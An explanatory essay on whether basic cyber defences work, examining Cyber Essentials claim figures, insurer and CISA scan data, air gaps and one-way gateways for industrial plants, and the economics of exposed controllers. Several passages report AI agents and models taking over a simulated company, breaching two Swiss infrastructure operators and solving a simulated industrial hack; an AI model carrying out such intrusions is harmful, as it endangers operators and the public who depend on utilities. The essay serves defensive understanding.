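The NCSC made much the same claim before criminals had AI agents. Computer Weekly's *UK businesses urged to ensure they do cyber security basics* quotes Ian Levy, then the NCSC's technical director, as saying that the basics would have prevented or greatly mitigated almost all of the previous year's incidents. The claim has held up through a large change in attackers' tools, which is a point in its favour. But organisations kept neglecting the same basics, so the claim is a poor guide to how many attacks the basics will actually prevent.

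The statement is plausible for the attacks of autumn 2026 but may be less true of later ones. Zero Energy followed many good practices, and two models still took it over, although they had a head start and no opponent.

### Insurance claims under Cyber Essentials

The most quoted evidence that basic measures work comes from Cyber Essentials, a British government certification scheme that requires firewalls, secure settings, prompt updates, access control and defence against malicious software. The NCSC's *Cyber Essentials brochure* explains that the scheme was designed with attacks from the internet using publicly known tools in mind. ARTEX and similar frameworks fit that description fairly well, but a model that invents its own techniques, as the Astra models did, does not.

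Organisations certified under the UK's Cyber Essentials scheme are 92% less likely to make a claim on cyber insurance. The NCSC says the figure comes from the company that provides the free insurance bundled with certification. In a 2024 speech for the scheme's tenth anniversary, cybersecurity minister Feryal Clark cited it as proof that the scheme works.

However, a firm that volunteers to be inspected for certification probably already takes security seriously, and may also have better staff and newer equipment. Suppose, with invented numbers, that uncertified firms make 100 claims per 10,000 firms and certified ones make eight. The benefit of certification depends on how many claims the certified firms would have made without it.

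| Claims without certification | Claims with certification | Reduction due to certification |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (no difference between the groups) | 8 | 92% |
| 25 (certified firms were already careful) | 8 | 68% |
| 10 (they were already very careful) | 8 | 20% |

The free policy could distort the comparison in another way. Firms that receive insurance automatically may not claim on it, because they forget they have it or the loss is too small to be worth claiming. Firms that pay for insurance may have bought it because they expect attacks. Both effects would make certified firms look safer than they are.

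Selection was probably strong, because so few organisations took part. The Record reported that just over 31,000 of more than five million eligible organisations, or about 0.6%, held a certificate in February 2024. *Cyber Essentials Has Record Year but Takeup Remains Low* (Muncaster, 2026) reported that the annual number of certificates had risen 20% to a record 61,430 by September 2026. Even if every certificate went to a different organisation, that would be only about 1.2% of five million.

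The official evaluation, published by the UK government in 2024, used a survey with 606 responses from current and former users, 33 interviews, three case studies and a comparison survey. These methods can show whether firms changed their habits and found the scheme worthwhile. They are less suited to measuring break-ins, since a firm may not know an intruder got in, and the firms that agree to answer may be the most satisfied.

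Clark also said that organisations that require their suppliers to be certified have fewer incidents through those suppliers. This comparison has the same problem, because an organisation careful enough to require certification probably also chooses and supervises its suppliers more carefully.

### Evidence from insurers and government scans

The American insurer Coalition found in its 2024 claims report that customers with Microsoft's remote-desktop service open to the internet were 2.5 times as likely to make a claim in 2023. Customers with one type of Cisco firewall exposed to the internet were nearly five times as likely. These comparisons are more relevant to taking systems off the internet than the Cyber Essentials figure, because they concern particular systems that an outsider can see.

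Selection is also a problem here. A company that leaves remote desktop open may neglect its passwords too, and a company with Cisco firewalls may be larger and more attractive to criminals. Removing the exposed system would not remove such differences. Coalition also sells security services, so it benefits if customers worry about exposure.

CISA runs a free programme that scans the internet-facing systems of organisations that sign up and reports the weaknesses it finds. CISA says participants typically reduce their risk and exposure by 40% within a year. This compares organisations with their own past, which removes many permanent differences between them. But some may have joined after a scare and would have made repairs anyway. The figure also measures visible weaknesses rather than break-ins. In the invented company, cutting the routes from four to two would be a 50% reduction, but an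 intruder could still reach the database.

None of these figures comes from a randomised trial. An agency could run one by offering scans to a random half of a group of similar organisations a year before the others, and comparing how many in each half had break-ins. Until someone does, the best reason to expect a benefit is that an outsider has no direct route to a system that is no longer online. The size of the benefit is unknown, because intruders may switch to another route.

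### Air gaps and one-way gateways

Separation matters most for operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment such as pumps, turbines and switches, because an error in these computers can cause physical damage, such as flooding a building. The strictest form of separation is an air gap, in which the control network has no wired or wireless connection to any other network.

An air gap removes an attacker's advantage in speed, because even an agent that can send 1,000 requests a second has no connection to send them over. Most AI agents rely on a language model on an outside server at every step. Malicious software that someone carries across the gap cannot reach that server, so it must follow instructions written in advance, unless it includes a model small enough to run on the plant's own computers.

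Total isolation is inconvenient because managers want to see how much water a plant is pumping without going there. A one-way gateway lets them do so. In a typical design, the plant's side has a light source and the office's side has a sensor, with no light source pointing back, so readings can leave the plant but no command can enter through the same device. This restriction is physical, whereas a firewall relies on software and settings that an intruder may be able to change.

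The receiving side of a one-way gateway cannot report that a message failed to arrive, so the sender usually repeats its data. No one can use the gateway to send in an update or restart a pump, so plants that need to do these things often add another connection, and the protection tends to fail there.

Remote maintenance is one way a plant can lose its air gap. A turbine's supplier may be hundreds of kilometres away and insist on a remote connection so that its engineers can diagnose a fault quickly. If staff leave that connection on after the repair, the plant has no air gap, even if its network diagram shows one. It is safer to keep the connection off until someone at the plant turns it on for a particular job, and to give the supplier access to only one machine.

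Malware can enter an isolated plant on the memory sticks or laptops that staff use to bring in updates. Stuxnet, discovered in 2010, reached equipment at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant this way. Plants can scan each memory stick at a separate station before use, but the scanner may not detect new malware.

These failures involve people, and an air gap still depends on human judgement. But it lets people work at a manageable pace, because they have to judge a few memory sticks a month instead of thousands of requests an hour.

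### How much industrial equipment is online?

Many control systems have no such separation. In November 2024 the internet-scanning company Censys reported about 145,000 exposed industrial control services in 175 countries, more than 48,000 of them in the United States. Such scans count any device that responds using an industrial protocol, so they cannot always distinguish a city's water pump from a hobbyist's thermostat or a researcher's decoy. They also cannot always show whether an outsider could change any settings. The Censys count predates the attack frameworks of 2026.

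A single system exposed to the internet can let attackers control physical equipment. In April 2025 intruders opened a valve at a dam in western Norway, and it stayed open for about four hours. Norwegian authorities blamed pro-Russian hackers, and the operator suspected they got in through a weak password on a control panel that anyone could reach online. Nobody was hurt, and AI had no known part in the attack.

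AI models have begun to succeed at such attacks in simulations. Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed Cooling Tower, AISI's simulated industrial control network, in three of ten attempts. No earlier model had done so. In the real attacks on two Swiss infrastructure operators, the agents got in but caused no major disruption.

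Surveys suggest that attacks on operations are common, but they do not show how many begin with an exposed device. *OT Cyberattacks Cost About $1 Million* (Hinton, 2026) describes a survey of 2,000 business and technology leaders for Claroty, which sells protection for industrial systems. In the survey, 58% said that an attack had hit their operations in the past year. Of those, 94% reported a financial loss, and the average loss was $1.04 million. The 58% may include attacks that never reached a plant's controllers, because an attack on an office network can also stop production, for example by preventing a factory from printing delivery labels.

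### Why old equipment stays online

Industrial machines often last for decades, much longer than the software that controls them. A pump from 2005 may still work perfectly with a controller whose maker no longer issues updates. Replacing that controller is harder than replacing an unsupported office laptop, which can be done in an afternoon. It can mean stopping the plant, testing the whole process again and sometimes buying a new pump.

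Cost also explains much of the exposure. Suppose private connections for a water company's 40 remote pumping stations would cost $2,000 each per year, or $80,000 in total. If an attack would cost the company $1.04 million, the average in Claroty's survey, the connections pay for themselves only if they lower the yearly chance of an attack by at least 7.7 percentage points. A company that estimates the whole risk at 1% a year will leave the stations online.

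AI can change that calculation even if the equipment stays the same. If agents search the whole internet for neglected controllers and raise the yearly risk to 10%, the expected loss is $104,000, and private connections become worthwhile provided they remove most of the risk. This is a reason to take seriously the NCSC's warning that a risk analysis from 2025 or earlier is probably out of date. The calculation still leaves out the losses that households, rather than the company, bear when they lose their water, so a company can save money by accepting a risk that is too high for the public.

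The NCSC blames much of Britain's exposure on years of buying "tech on the cheap". It told organisations to replace or disconnect any internet-facing system that they cannot scan, patch or monitor, and to assume until then that an intruder may already be inside. For a controller that must keep running, the cheapest first step is often to keep the machine but remove its direct connection to the internet. Staff who need access then connect through a newer, supported device, which someone must also keep updated.
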